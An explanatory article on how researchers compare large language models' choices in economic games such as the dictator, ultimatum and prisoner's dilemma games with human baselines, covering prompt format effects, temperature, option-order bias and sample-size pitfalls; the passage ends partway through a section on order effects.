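# Inherent biases in language models' choices compared with human choices in social decision-making experiments

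## The experiments, the human results and what counts as a model bias

Economic games are short experiments in which people divide money with a stranger, pool it with others or decide whether to cooperate. Economists and psychologists have used them for more than half a century to measure fairness, trust and cooperation under fixed rules. Researchers now give the same games to large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare the answers with published human results. Some hope to use models as cheap substitutes for human subjects, while others want to know how the models behave when a decision affects someone else.

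The practice took shape in 2023. The economist John Horton used the term "homo silicus", a play on *homo economicus*, for a language model that a researcher treats as a simulated economic agent and puts through a known experiment. Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who worked on political opinion, gave a model descriptions of real survey respondents and called its answers "silicon samples". By August 2024, *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) listed 12 papers in which language models played the dictator game and 14 in which they played the prisoner's dilemma.

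### The games and how people play them

Any comparison needs a human baseline, which is the published distribution of human choices in the same task. For most of these games, the baseline comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments.

The dictator game is the simplest experiment. One person receives a sum of money, say €10, and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. Because the stranger cannot respond, economists treat the gift as a measure of altruism or of a preference for fairness. Dictators give about 28% on average, and Bin Tareaf (2026) used this figure as the baseline for twelve models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analysed the standard meta-study, Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), and most of its results held up, but they found that dictators give less if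 they can also take money from the stranger. A model therefore has to play the same version of the game as the people it is compared with.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. Economists usually interpret a rejection as a willingness to lose money rather than accept unfair treatment, and an offer as a mixture of fairness and fear of rejection. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4% and an average rejection rate of 16.2%. Individual studies varied widely, with an average offer of 26% in one study in Peru and 51% in one in Japan. The analysis excluded studies without real money at stake. Models never have money at stake, so any comparison with these results sets unpaid choices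 against paid ones.

In the trust game a trustor decides how much of an endowment to send to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Researchers take the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness. The largest meta-analysis, by Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, covers 162 replications and more than 23,000 participants. Its averages, as Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, give them, are 50% sent and 37% of the available amount returned. Kovacs and colleagues ran the game themselves with 7,236 people in six countries and got 60% and 34%. They also found that giving in the dictator game predicted sending better than anything else they measured, which suggests that "trust" in this game is partly plain generosity. (A practical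 trap: their "available amount" includes the trustee's own endowment. Anyone comparing a model with a published return rate has to divide by the same thing.)

A public goods game extends the problem to a group. In Kovacs and colleagues' version, four people each hold 10 units and choose how many to put into a joint project. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and splits it equally among them. Each unit contributed earns the group 1.6 but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so contributions measure willingness to cooperate at a private cost. In Bin Tareaf's human baseline for a ten-round game, contributions start at about 50% of the endowment and fall to about 15%. The usual explanation is conditional cooperation, meaning that many people give if others give and cut back when others do. When a simple program followed this rule in Bin Tareaf's set-up, its contributions fell from 48%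 to 7%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Bin Tareaf's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the repeated game, the same pair plays several rounds, here ten, and the share of cooperative choices measures how often players cooperate despite the temptation to defect.

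Bin Tareaf puts human cooperation at 20 to 50%, citing Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), a meta-study of 96 prisoner's dilemma experiments with more than 3,500 participants. This is the least precise of the baselines. An older meta-analysis by Sally (1995) found rates from 5% to 96.9% across 37 studies, with an average of 47.4%. Much of that variation comes from the payoffs. Mengel explains in a post for the LSE that people defect because they are tempted to exploit a cooperator or because they risk being the only one who cooperates. Risk best explains the differences between one-shot games, while temptation best explains those between games with a fixed number of rounds. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) likewise found that the game's parameters significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start. A human study with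 the same payoffs and number of rounds is therefore a much better baseline than the general range.

The 11–20 money-request game tests reasoning about another player more than generosity. Two players each request a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receive what they request. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. The obvious request is 20, the best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on, so a request shows roughly how many steps ahead a player has thought. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) reports the requests of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv. The most common request was 17, at 32%. Another 30% asked for 18, 12% for 19 and 6% for 20, and the remaining 20% asked for 11 to 16. The paper gives the whole distribution of requests, which most of the meta-analyses do not. Oosterbeek and colleagues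 had only averages, because most papers on the ultimatum game do not report how much offers varied.

### How a language model produces a choice

When researchers say that a model "gives" €5 or "cooperates", they are describing a piece of sampled text. The model receives text split into tokens (words, parts of words or digits) and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

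Suppose a prompt describes the dictator game and the model has written "I would transfer €" so far. It might assign a probability of 0.7 to "5", 0.2 to "3" and 0.1 to "0" as the next word. Over many repeats, about 70% of the answers will then be €5, and the average gift will be €4.10. The researcher can change these probabilities by setting a *temperature*, T, which raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.7, Bin Tareaf's default, the probabilities become about 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05, and the average gift rises to about €4.48. As T approaches zero, the answer is €5 every time. The average of a model's answers and their spread, meaning how much they vary between repeats, therefore both depend partly on the temperature the researcher sets.

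The probabilities also depend on all the text before the answer. This includes the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message (for example, "You are taking part in an experiment"). The system prompt may contain a persona, a description of a person for the model to answer as. The text before the answer also includes any reasoning the model has already written. When Bin Tareaf asked the model Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before choosing in the prisoner's dilemma, its cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points.

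Training also matters, so a result from a base model may not hold for a chat-tuned model. A base model has learned only to predict text, so when given the rules of a game, it continues the document. A chat-tuned model has been trained further, on instructions and on ratings of its replies, to behave as an assistant. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a good assistant tends to be positive and deferential in ways that typical people are not.

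### Three meanings of "bias"

Researchers use "bias" in at least three senses. A model's choices may differ from human choices. They may differ from a rational benchmark, usually the choice of a player who cares only about money and expects the same of everyone else. Or they may depend on irrelevant features of the question, such as which option comes first. Anthis and colleagues define bias more narrowly, as systematic inaccuracy in representing particular social groups. In comparisons with human subjects, "bias" mainly means a departure from human choices.

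That meaning is easy to confuse with the rational one, because people's own choices are far from the benchmark in nearly every game.

| Choice | Human baseline | Self-interested benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator: share given | about 28% | nothing |
| Ultimatum: share offered | about 40% | smallest possible amount |
| Ultimatum: offers rejected | about 16% | no positive offer |
| Trust: share sent | about 50% | nothing |
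| Trust: share returned | about 37% | nothing |
| Public goods: share contributed | about 50%, falling to 15% | nothing |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | about 20–50% | never |
| 11–20 game: request | most often 17 | a mixture, most often 15 or 16 |

A model that kept all the money in the dictator game would be rational in this narrow sense but strongly biased by the human standard, under which an unbiased model would give 28%.

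The 11–20 game has two rational benchmarks, the equilibrium and the most profitable request against the people actually playing. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy. Players ask for 15 a quarter of the time, 16 another quarter, and higher numbers less and less often, so every number from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average. Only 7% of Arad and Rubinstein's students chose 15 or 16, whereas the equilibrium share is half. Against those students, the best request is 17, which earns 17 shekels plus a 30% chance of 20 more, or 23 on average. A request of 19 earns 20.2. Anthis and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which language models almost always asked for 19 or 20. These requests do not match the students' choices, the equilibrium or the most profitable request. A model that always asked for 17 would match the most common human request and earn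 the most against the students, but it would not reproduce the variety in their answers.

### What an observed difference contains

Brookins and colleagues gave a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to GPT-3.5, an early chat model from OpenAI. Lu and colleagues report that the model cooperated 65.4% of the time, compared with 37% in a meta-analysis of human experiments. The raw difference is 28 points, and a difference like this can have several causes.

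For an average choice, the parts fit into one line:

$$\bar{y}_f = \mu_H + L + F_f + e$$

Here $\bar{y}_f$ is the model's average answer when the question is asked in format $f$, and $\mu_H$ is the human average. $L$ is the level shift, the stable difference between the model's average choice and the human one. $F_f$ is the format effect, the part of the answer that comes from order, labels or wording that carry no information about the decision. $e$ is sampling noise, the random variation in which answers were sampled.

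Suppose a model in a €10 dictator game gives €5 on average when the possible amounts are listed from low to high, and €3 when they are listed from high to low. Its adjusted response, the average over both orders, is €4. The human average is €2.80, so the level shift is €1.20, and the format effect is €1 in either direction. A researcher who used only the low-to-high list would report a difference of €2.20, almost half of which comes from the format. If single answers have a standard deviation of €2, increasing the number of answers from 25 to 400 reduces the standard error from €0.40 to €0.10 but leaves the format effect at €1.

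Real format effects can be much larger than this. Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma appeared, without changing any words or payoffs. Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate dropped 58 percentage points, from 85% to about 27%, which moved it from far above the human range to inside it. Only 8 of the 71 testable comparisons that varied just the presentation showed a significant shift, but nobody can tell in advance which models and games will show one. These were fairly small open models, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

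A level shift must also be stable by definition, but the gap between models and people can vary with the condition. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), models generally cooperated more than people did over 100 rounds, and the gap was widest when opponents changed from round to round. People cooperated more with a fixed opponent than with changing ones, while the models on the whole cooperated slightly less. The gap therefore has to be measured in each condition rather than summarized in a single number.

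Averages do not show differences in spread. Suppose ten people play the €10 dictator game: four give nothing, one gives €3 and five give €5, for an average of €2.80. Two models then play ten times each. Model A gives €4 every time. Model B gives nothing twice and €5 eight times. Both models average €4, which is €1.20 more than the human average. But Model A always makes a choice that none of the ten people made, while Model B makes the two most common human choices in the wrong proportions. The Wasserstein distance from the human distribution, which is how far choices must move on average to turn one distribution into the other, is €2.20 for Model A and €1.20 for Model B.

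GPT-3.5 partly resembled Model A. Lu and colleagues report that in Brookins and colleagues' dictator game it gave more than people do on average and never kept all the money, though there are always some people who do. Model B looks more human, but researchers should check why its answers vary before treating them as a mixture of selfish and fair choices. If both of its zeros came from prompts that listed the amounts from high to low, the apparent spread is an effect of the prompt format.

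## Setting up a comparison between a model and human subjects

When people play a dictator game, much of the setting is already in place, because each subject plays for their own money and answers once. With a language model, the researcher has to establish in the prompt whose money it is and who the other player is. The researcher also chooses the system prompt, the wording, the temperature and a rule for handling answers that make no sense. Several of these choices can shift a model's average by tens of percentage points, so the researcher should set them out in a written plan before collecting any answers.

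### Whose choice to ask for

A researcher can ask a model to divide money for itself, answer as a persona, advise a user who is playing, or decide on a user's behalf. None of these exactly matches the situation behind the human baselines, in which people make decisions about their own money.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, compared a model's own choices with its advice in the ultimatum game. They gave six models totals of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. In one set of prompts the model had the money, and in the other a user asked how much to propose. The responder was either a person or another AI model, which makes sixteen combinations. They ran each combination 100 times at first, then cut this to 50 because the answers barely varied. They also asked for the lowest share the responder should accept.

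The table gives average offers as a share of the total, and the estimated change in percentage points when one feature of the prompt changes. (B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size.)

| Model | Average offer | Advising a person | Human responder | Total ten times larger | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | −10.2 | +6.8 | +0.1 | 0.2% |
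| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | −1.1 | −23.6 | +5.7 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | −12.8 | +27.2 | −4.8 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −71.6 | −1.8 | −6.0 | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +0.9 | +6.6 | −5.5 | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −5.3 | +12.9 | −15.6 | 36.3% |

The larger Llama model's average of 44%, close to the human 40%, combines two very different answers. By these estimates, the model offered another AI about 92% of $10 when playing for itself and recommended about 20% when advising a person. Part of that drop may come from the wording, since only the advice prompts began "I need your help with an economic problem." To isolate the effect of the role, a researcher would have to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

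For some models, it matters as much whether the prompt describes the opponent as a person or an AI. DeepSeek offered 27 points more to a person than to an AI, while Gemma offered 24 points less to a person. People in the baseline studies mostly played other people, so the prompt should normally describe a human opponent.

A generous ultimatum offer is also weak evidence of altruism. Araujo and Uhlig first suggested that training for politeness might explain offers above half. But the models' stated reasons mostly concerned the risk of rejection. For example, Mistral once recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 to make acceptance likely. In a revised version of the paper, they attribute the altruistic offers to this risk. Stated reasons may not reflect what produced an answer, so the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot reject the offer, is a better test of generosity.

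If a model decides on a user's behalf, people may not want it to do what they would do themselves. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate every whole-pound split of £10 in a dictator game, from very inappropriate (−1) to very appropriate (+1). Half rated a human dictator, and half rated a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, so the answers show what people believe others find appropriate. Both groups rated the even split highest, but eight of the eleven splits got lower ratings when a model made them. The largest drop was 0.21, for giving £4, and the rating for the even split fell by 0.20.

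Their second experiment asked 1,505 people in the US how appropriate it is to reject offers in the ultimatum game. Participants found it at least as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to reject it themselves. They found it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half if it came from a model than if it came from a person, perhaps because such an offer is unfair to the person the model represents. For low offers, there was no significant difference.

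These results concern norms, and behaviour can differ from them. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected low offers from an AI more often than low offers from a person. Still, a study of delegation can use the norms as a second benchmark. A model that always gives half gives 22 points more than the average human dictator but follows the norm for a delegate. The study should report both comparisons.

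### System prompts and neutral rewordings

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the surrounding text affects models' choices in the dictator game. It tested one model from each of the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok, Gemini, GPT, Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families. In the standard set-up, the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." and the model had $10 to divide. The study then varied one feature at a time, using eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units.

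One system prompt was empty, three were very short, and four were the much longer prompts of the commercial DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini assistants. The units included several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice. The team wrote ten neutral wordings of the question by hand so that no single phrasing would determine the result. They ran each wording ten times at temperature 1, which gave up to 100 answers per model and setting.

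In every setting, most models' choices centred on an even split, well above the 28% that humans gave. When these models departed from an even split, they usually gave more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Qwen was the exception, keeping the larger share more often than the others did. The short system prompts had little effect on any model except Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models markedly more generous, and Grok's had a similar effect on Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's long prompt had no comparable effect, so length alone cannot explain the increase.

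Gemini's answers also changed with small differences in wording. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". This is a format effect, because both names refer to the same currency. A difference between bitcoin and dollars could instead reflect the stakes, since ten bitcoin are worth much more than ten dollars.

A study of a model's default behaviour can use a short system prompt or none, as long as it reports the exact text. A study of a commercial chatbot needs the long system prompt that the chatbot runs with in public use. Both kinds of study should test several neutral wordings and vary the order and labels of any answer options.

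Einwiller and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so they needed only 24 settings per model instead of the 512 possible combinations. This design cannot show whether a feature's effect depends on the other features. Such dependence was strong in Araujo and Uhlig's data, where adding up the separate effects of the stake, the role and the opponent explained 29% of the variation in Gemma's offers, while letting the effects depend on each other explained 89%. A small study can at least test the combinations that matter most to its claim.

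Even a stable 50/50 split is hard to interpret. A model might give half to reduce inequality, to benefit the other player, or because half is the obvious number. *Uncovering the Fairness of AI* (Dodivers and Rafaï, 2025) separated these explanations by changing how much a gift is worth to the recipient. Suppose the experimenter doubles whatever a dictator gives out of €10. A player who wants equal outcomes now gives €3.33, which leaves both with €6.67. An altruistic player has a reason to give more than before, because each euro does more good. A player who picks the obvious number still gives €5. ChatGPT-3.5's gifts fitted the obvious-number explanation, while GPT-4o's fitted altruism better than a dislike of inequality.

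### Stakes and hypothetical money

Models aren't paid for their choices, and people behave differently when they play without pay. In a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, people playing for real money offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave in the dictator game, as one would expect if they feared rejection. When the money was hypothetical, the amounts in the two games did not differ significantly.

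The size of real stakes matters too. Andersen and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in villages in northeast India, where players split totals from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Average offers fell from 24% of the smallest total to 12% of the largest, although only 24 proposers played for the largest.

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave Andersen and colleagues' instructions to ten models. They added a 200,000-rupee stake and a dictator version of the game, and told the model that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees. Each model answered 150 times in each of the 20 conditions. In every prompt, the researchers told the model to respond as if it were human and promised it payment in cash.

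For stakes up to 20,000 rupees, average ultimatum offers ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 4% for DeepSeek-R1 to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45% for GPT-5.1. The human average was 19%, less than half the usual 40%, probably because the instructions explain at length why a proposer should offer as little as possible. Models should therefore be compared with people who received the same instructions, not just the same rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered 37%, which is slightly stingy compared with the usual 40% but almost twice what people offered after reading the same text.

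Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily as the stakes rose, from 6% to zero. Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 offered 0.5% of 200 rupees, 19% of 2,000 and 0.5% of 20,000. The jump at 2,000 looks more like a reaction to that particular number than to the size of the stakes. Running the same prompt with 1,900 and 2,100 rupees would be an easy way to check.

Nine of the ten models made lower offers, by up to 15 points, when told that they already had 493 rupees, while Andersen and colleagues found no significant wealth effect in people.

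Five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five do not understand the strategic difference between the games. That may be too harsh, since people playing for hypothetical money do not clearly show the difference either. But GPT-4 gave 49% as a dictator and offered only 23% when the responder could refuse, and hypothetical money does not explain a reversal that large. The ultimatum instructions contain a longer argument for low offers, which may have lowered some models' offers.

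For a model, a stake is just a number in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning at one point referred to the situation as "a hypothetical scenario", despite the promise of cash. Varying the stake can show whether the model's answers change with the amount as people's do, which matters if the model is supposed to stand in for people, but it can't show how much the model values money, because it has none to gain or lose. If human data exist from an unpaid version of the game, they are a closer comparison than data from a paid one.

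### Temperature, refusals and unreadable answers

Temperature 1 is a natural setting for studying the spread of a model's choices, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Polachek and colleagues instead used each model's default setting. Defaults can differ between providers, so a difference in spread between two models may be partly due to their settings.

A study should also record the exact model versions. Polachek and colleagues report results for "GPT-5.1" and "Opus 4.1", but their list of technical identifiers shows GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 instead. Anyone repeating the study would have to guess which models it used.

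The researcher also needs a way to turn the model's text into a number. Einwiller and colleagues let the models answer freely and then had each model convert its own answer into amounts kept and given. This is a weakness because if one model often misreads its own answers, the mistake looks like a difference in generosity between models. Araujo and Uhlig required a fixed format with both amounts and discarded answers that did not add up to the total. Polachek and colleagues asked for only a single number, which is easy to read but leaves most models no room to reason before answering. Researchers can avoid both problems by letting models answer freely, converting every answer with the same fixed rule or the same separate model, and having a person check a sample of the conversions.

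All three teams dropped answers they could not use, which can shift an average by more than sampling noise does. At the 2,000-rupee stake, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave usable ultimatum offers in only 188 of 300 attempts. These offers averaged 38.7% of the stake, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The average would have been 24% if the 112 missing answers had all been offers of nothing, and 43% if they had all been offers of half. A study should therefore report the share of refusals and unreadable answers in each condition, and a range like this one.

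### What counts as one observation

Suppose a study collects one answer from each of 1,000 people and 1,000 answers from a model. The model's answers are more like repeated measurements of one subject. Sampling the model more times narrows the error bar around its average answer without increasing the number of subjects.

When Polachek and colleagues repeated the instruction to respond as a human at the end of the ultimatum game prompt, Sonnet 4.5 offered 30% in all 1,500 of its answers, so the standard error was zero. Without the repeated instruction, its average offer was about 7 percentage points higher.

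Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, uses the term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of treating such dependent answers as independent, and recommends deciding on the unit of analysis before the experiment. Practice still varies. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) counts 60 "LLM-participants" for each model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how harmful behaviour spreads in models after further training, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every answer separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

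The disagreement is partly about what a model should represent. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes three possibilities: one representative agent, a whole population from which each answer is a random draw, or a collection of identities that prompts can call up. Treating each answer as a separate person makes sense only under the population view. Liang doubts that view because model answers vary far less than human ones.

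A standard formula from survey sampling, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, shows how much repeated answers are worth:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of answers per wording, and $\rho$ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between wordings. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5:

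| Wordings | Repeats of each | Total answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |

With ten wordings, collecting 10,000 answers instead of 100 adds almost no information. Spreading 1,000 answers over 100 wordings instead of ten raises the effective sample size about ninefold, to 182. That sample still describes how one model responds to different wordings, so it cannot stand in for 182 people. The simplest analysis averages the repeated answers to each wording and treats those averages as the data.

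A claim about language models in general requires testing many models, just as a claim about people requires testing many people. But models are a poor random sample. Several may come from the same company or be trained on similar text, and some are trained on other models' output. For example, the DeepSeek model in Araujo and Uhlig's study is a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. There are also few models to test, and *GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

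An average over models can also hide how far individual models are from humans. In Polachek and colleagues' study, the ten models' average offers had a mean of about 24%, which is 5 percentage points above the human figure, but only two of the models were within 5 points of that figure. Researchers therefore need to report each model's results first and present any average across models as a description of that particular set.

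## What goes wrong when models answer survey questions

Survey researchers have studied how language models choose between listed options more closely than researchers who use economic games, and most of their findings also apply to those games. A dictator game that lists eleven possible gifts has the format of a multiple-choice question. A model's answers to such a question can form a stable and plausible distribution that has little to do with the question's content.

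### Reading an answer from token probabilities

Researchers can estimate a model's distribution of answers by asking it the same question many times and counting the replies, but many survey studies use a quicker method. They write a prompt with the question and lettered options, ending in "Answer:". They then take the model's next-token probabilities for only "A", "B" and so on, and rescale them to add up to one.

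Suppose a question asks for a person's sex, with the options "A. Male" and "B. Female". The model assigns a probability of 0.42 to "A", 0.18 to "B" and the remaining 0.40 to other tokens, such as "The". Rescaling the probabilities for "A" and "B" to sum to 1 gives 70% male (0.42/0.60) and 30% female. This result omits the 40% that went to other tokens.

Chat-tuned models can put most of their probability on tokens other than the answer letters, and that probability is discarded. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) had to instruct GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to respond with a single letter. Without that instruction, for most questions, no answer letter was among the five most probable tokens, and OpenAI's interface showed only those five.

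When 70 out of 100 people tick "male" in a survey, each of them would tick the same box tomorrow, so the variation lies between people. A model's 70% is a single system's rescaled probability for its next token. It may reflect how often the training text mentions men, how little the prompt reveals about the person, or a tendency to write "A", and the number would look the same in each case.

How researchers read a model's answer can also change the result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which the first-token probabilities of chat-tuned models did not match the models' full written answers. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared several ways of generating answers from ten open models and found that agreement with individual people's answers varied strongly between methods.

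### The preference for "A" and how to remove it

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks about sex, age, education, health insurance, work and income. They put these questions to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

Their first measure was entropy, which shows how evenly answers are spread over the options. For a question with $k$ options, where option $i$ has share $p_i$, the normalized version is

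$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

Normalized entropy equals 1 if every option is equally likely and 0 if all answers fall on one option. With two options, a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47.

The entropy of people's answers varies greatly from question to question. It is close to 1 for the question about sex, but much lower for the question of whether someone has given birth in the past 12 months, because most people answer "no". The base models' entropy hardly differed between these two questions. It depended mainly on model size, with larger models giving more even answers whatever the question. The researchers therefore suspected that something other than the questions' content was driving the answers.

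They tested for a preference for the letter A by printing each question with its options in every possible order. Each answer then takes its turn beside each letter, so a model that responds only to content should choose "A" with probability $1/k$ on average. The *A-bias* is the departure from that figure:

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{“A”}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

Take a model that picks "A" 70% of the time in both orders of the sex question:

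| Order of options | Picks "A" | Reports male | Reports female |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Male, B. Female | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| A. Female, B. Male | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 50% | 50% |

The A-bias is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The adjusted response, which is the average over all orders, is 50% male. A researcher who used only the first order would conclude that the model represents a mostly male population, and one who used only the second would conclude the opposite.

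Averaging the two orders preserves a real preference. If another model reports 80% male when "Male" is option A and 60% when it is option B, its adjusted response is 70%. It picks "A" 80% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, so its A-bias is 0.10. By the same arithmetic, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rates of 85% and about 27% in the two orders of Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma give an adjusted rate of 56% and a position bias of 0.29.

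All 43 models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong after chat tuning as before.

In this test "A" always came first, so the effects of letter and position could not be separated. In a further experiment with open base models, the researchers shuffled both and found that the letter mattered more than the position, possibly because "A" so often begins an English sentence. To check this, they replaced the label "B" with "I", an even more common opening, and small models began to prefer "I". Labels such as R, S and N weakened the letter effect somewhat, but position then had a stronger effect on the models' answers. Averaging over answer orders is therefore a safer remedy than changing the labels.

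### Even answers and the groups they seem to represent

After the adjustment, the base models' answers were close to uniform on nearly every question, regardless of model size. The chat-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but did not move consistently closer to the census responses.

To measure the distance between the model's answers $R$ and the population's answers $C$, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

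$$\mathrm{KL}(R \,\|\, C) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \log \frac{R_i}{C_i}$$

This measure is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Averaged over the questions, every model's answers were closer to a uniform distribution than to the answers of the US population or of any single state. GPT-4's answers came closest to people's, but they were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

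This matters for a popular kind of study that measures whose opinions a model reflects. Suppose a model answers an opinion question 50/50, while 55% of people agree in one group and 80% in another. With logarithms to base 2, the model's divergence is 0.007 from the first group and 0.32 from the second, so it seems to represent the first. But because the model answers 50/50, the score depends only on how divided each group is. A third group in which only 20% agree would also score 0.32, although its majority holds the opposite view to the second group's.

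Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census questions and in thousands of further questions from opinion surveys. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier reported that base models were most aligned with lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, and poorly aligned with widowed people and those over 65. In the surveys behind that finding, the well-matched groups spread their answers across the options more evenly than any other income, ideological or religious group. Widowed people and the over-65s spread theirs less evenly than any other marital-status or age group.

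The results held when the researchers tried eight other prompts on the open models, including one that told the model to answer as if it lived in a US household. This makes it less likely that the models failed to answer like Americans only because the original question gave no context. The largest models were a partial exception, as chat tuning seemed to bring answers closer to the census in models above 70 billion parameters. Before the adjustment, three large chat-tuned Llama models also did not show the link between how evenly a group's answers were spread and how closely the model appeared to align with that group. The result dates from 2023–24 and was weakest for the models most like today's.

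In economic games, a model that answers uniformly at random can seem generous or human-like even though it has no preference. If it picks a whole-euro gift from €0 to €10, it gives €5 on average, or 50%, which looks far more generous than the human average of 28%. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates 50% of the time, which is within the human range.

A model that picks "A" every time has an adjusted response of 50%, so a result of 50% also does not mean that a model's answers vary when the order of the options stays the same. Studies should report the answers for each order as well as the average.

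### Changes that move people and changes that move models

Survey designers know many of the habits people have when answering questions. Some people tend to agree with whatever a question states, and the order of options can affect which one they choose. A model that stands in for people should have the same habits and ignore the same things.

Tjuatja and colleagues tested both requirements on nine models, using 2,578 pairs of questions, each consisting of an original and an altered version. Some alterations shift people's answers in a known direction, while others, such as typing errors, make no significant difference. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models generally did not respond to the alterations as people do. Training on human ratings made models less sensitive to the alterations that affect people's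 answers and more sensitive to those that do not.

A model's answers might not change in response to a leading phrase that would sway human respondents, but might change because of a misspelled word. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to pretest a questionnaire on a model.

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, to nine models in more than 167,000 simulated interviews. They tested ten changes to the wording and answer options. All nine models favoured the last option. Larger models were generally more robust, but paraphrasing a question or making several changes at once still affected every model's answers.

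According to survey research that *GYROval* cites, people tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. A language model reads text, so by this comparison the preference for the last option in Rupprecht and colleagues' models is the reverse of the human one. It is also the reverse of the A-bias that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured. *GYROval* treats the size of option bias as well established but its direction as disputed.

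### Order effects in current models

The newest models show little order bias when a question has a right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in law-school admission tests and found no significant position bias. Frontier models changed 0.5% to 6.2% of their answers, while small models changed 25% to 30%, about equally in both directions.

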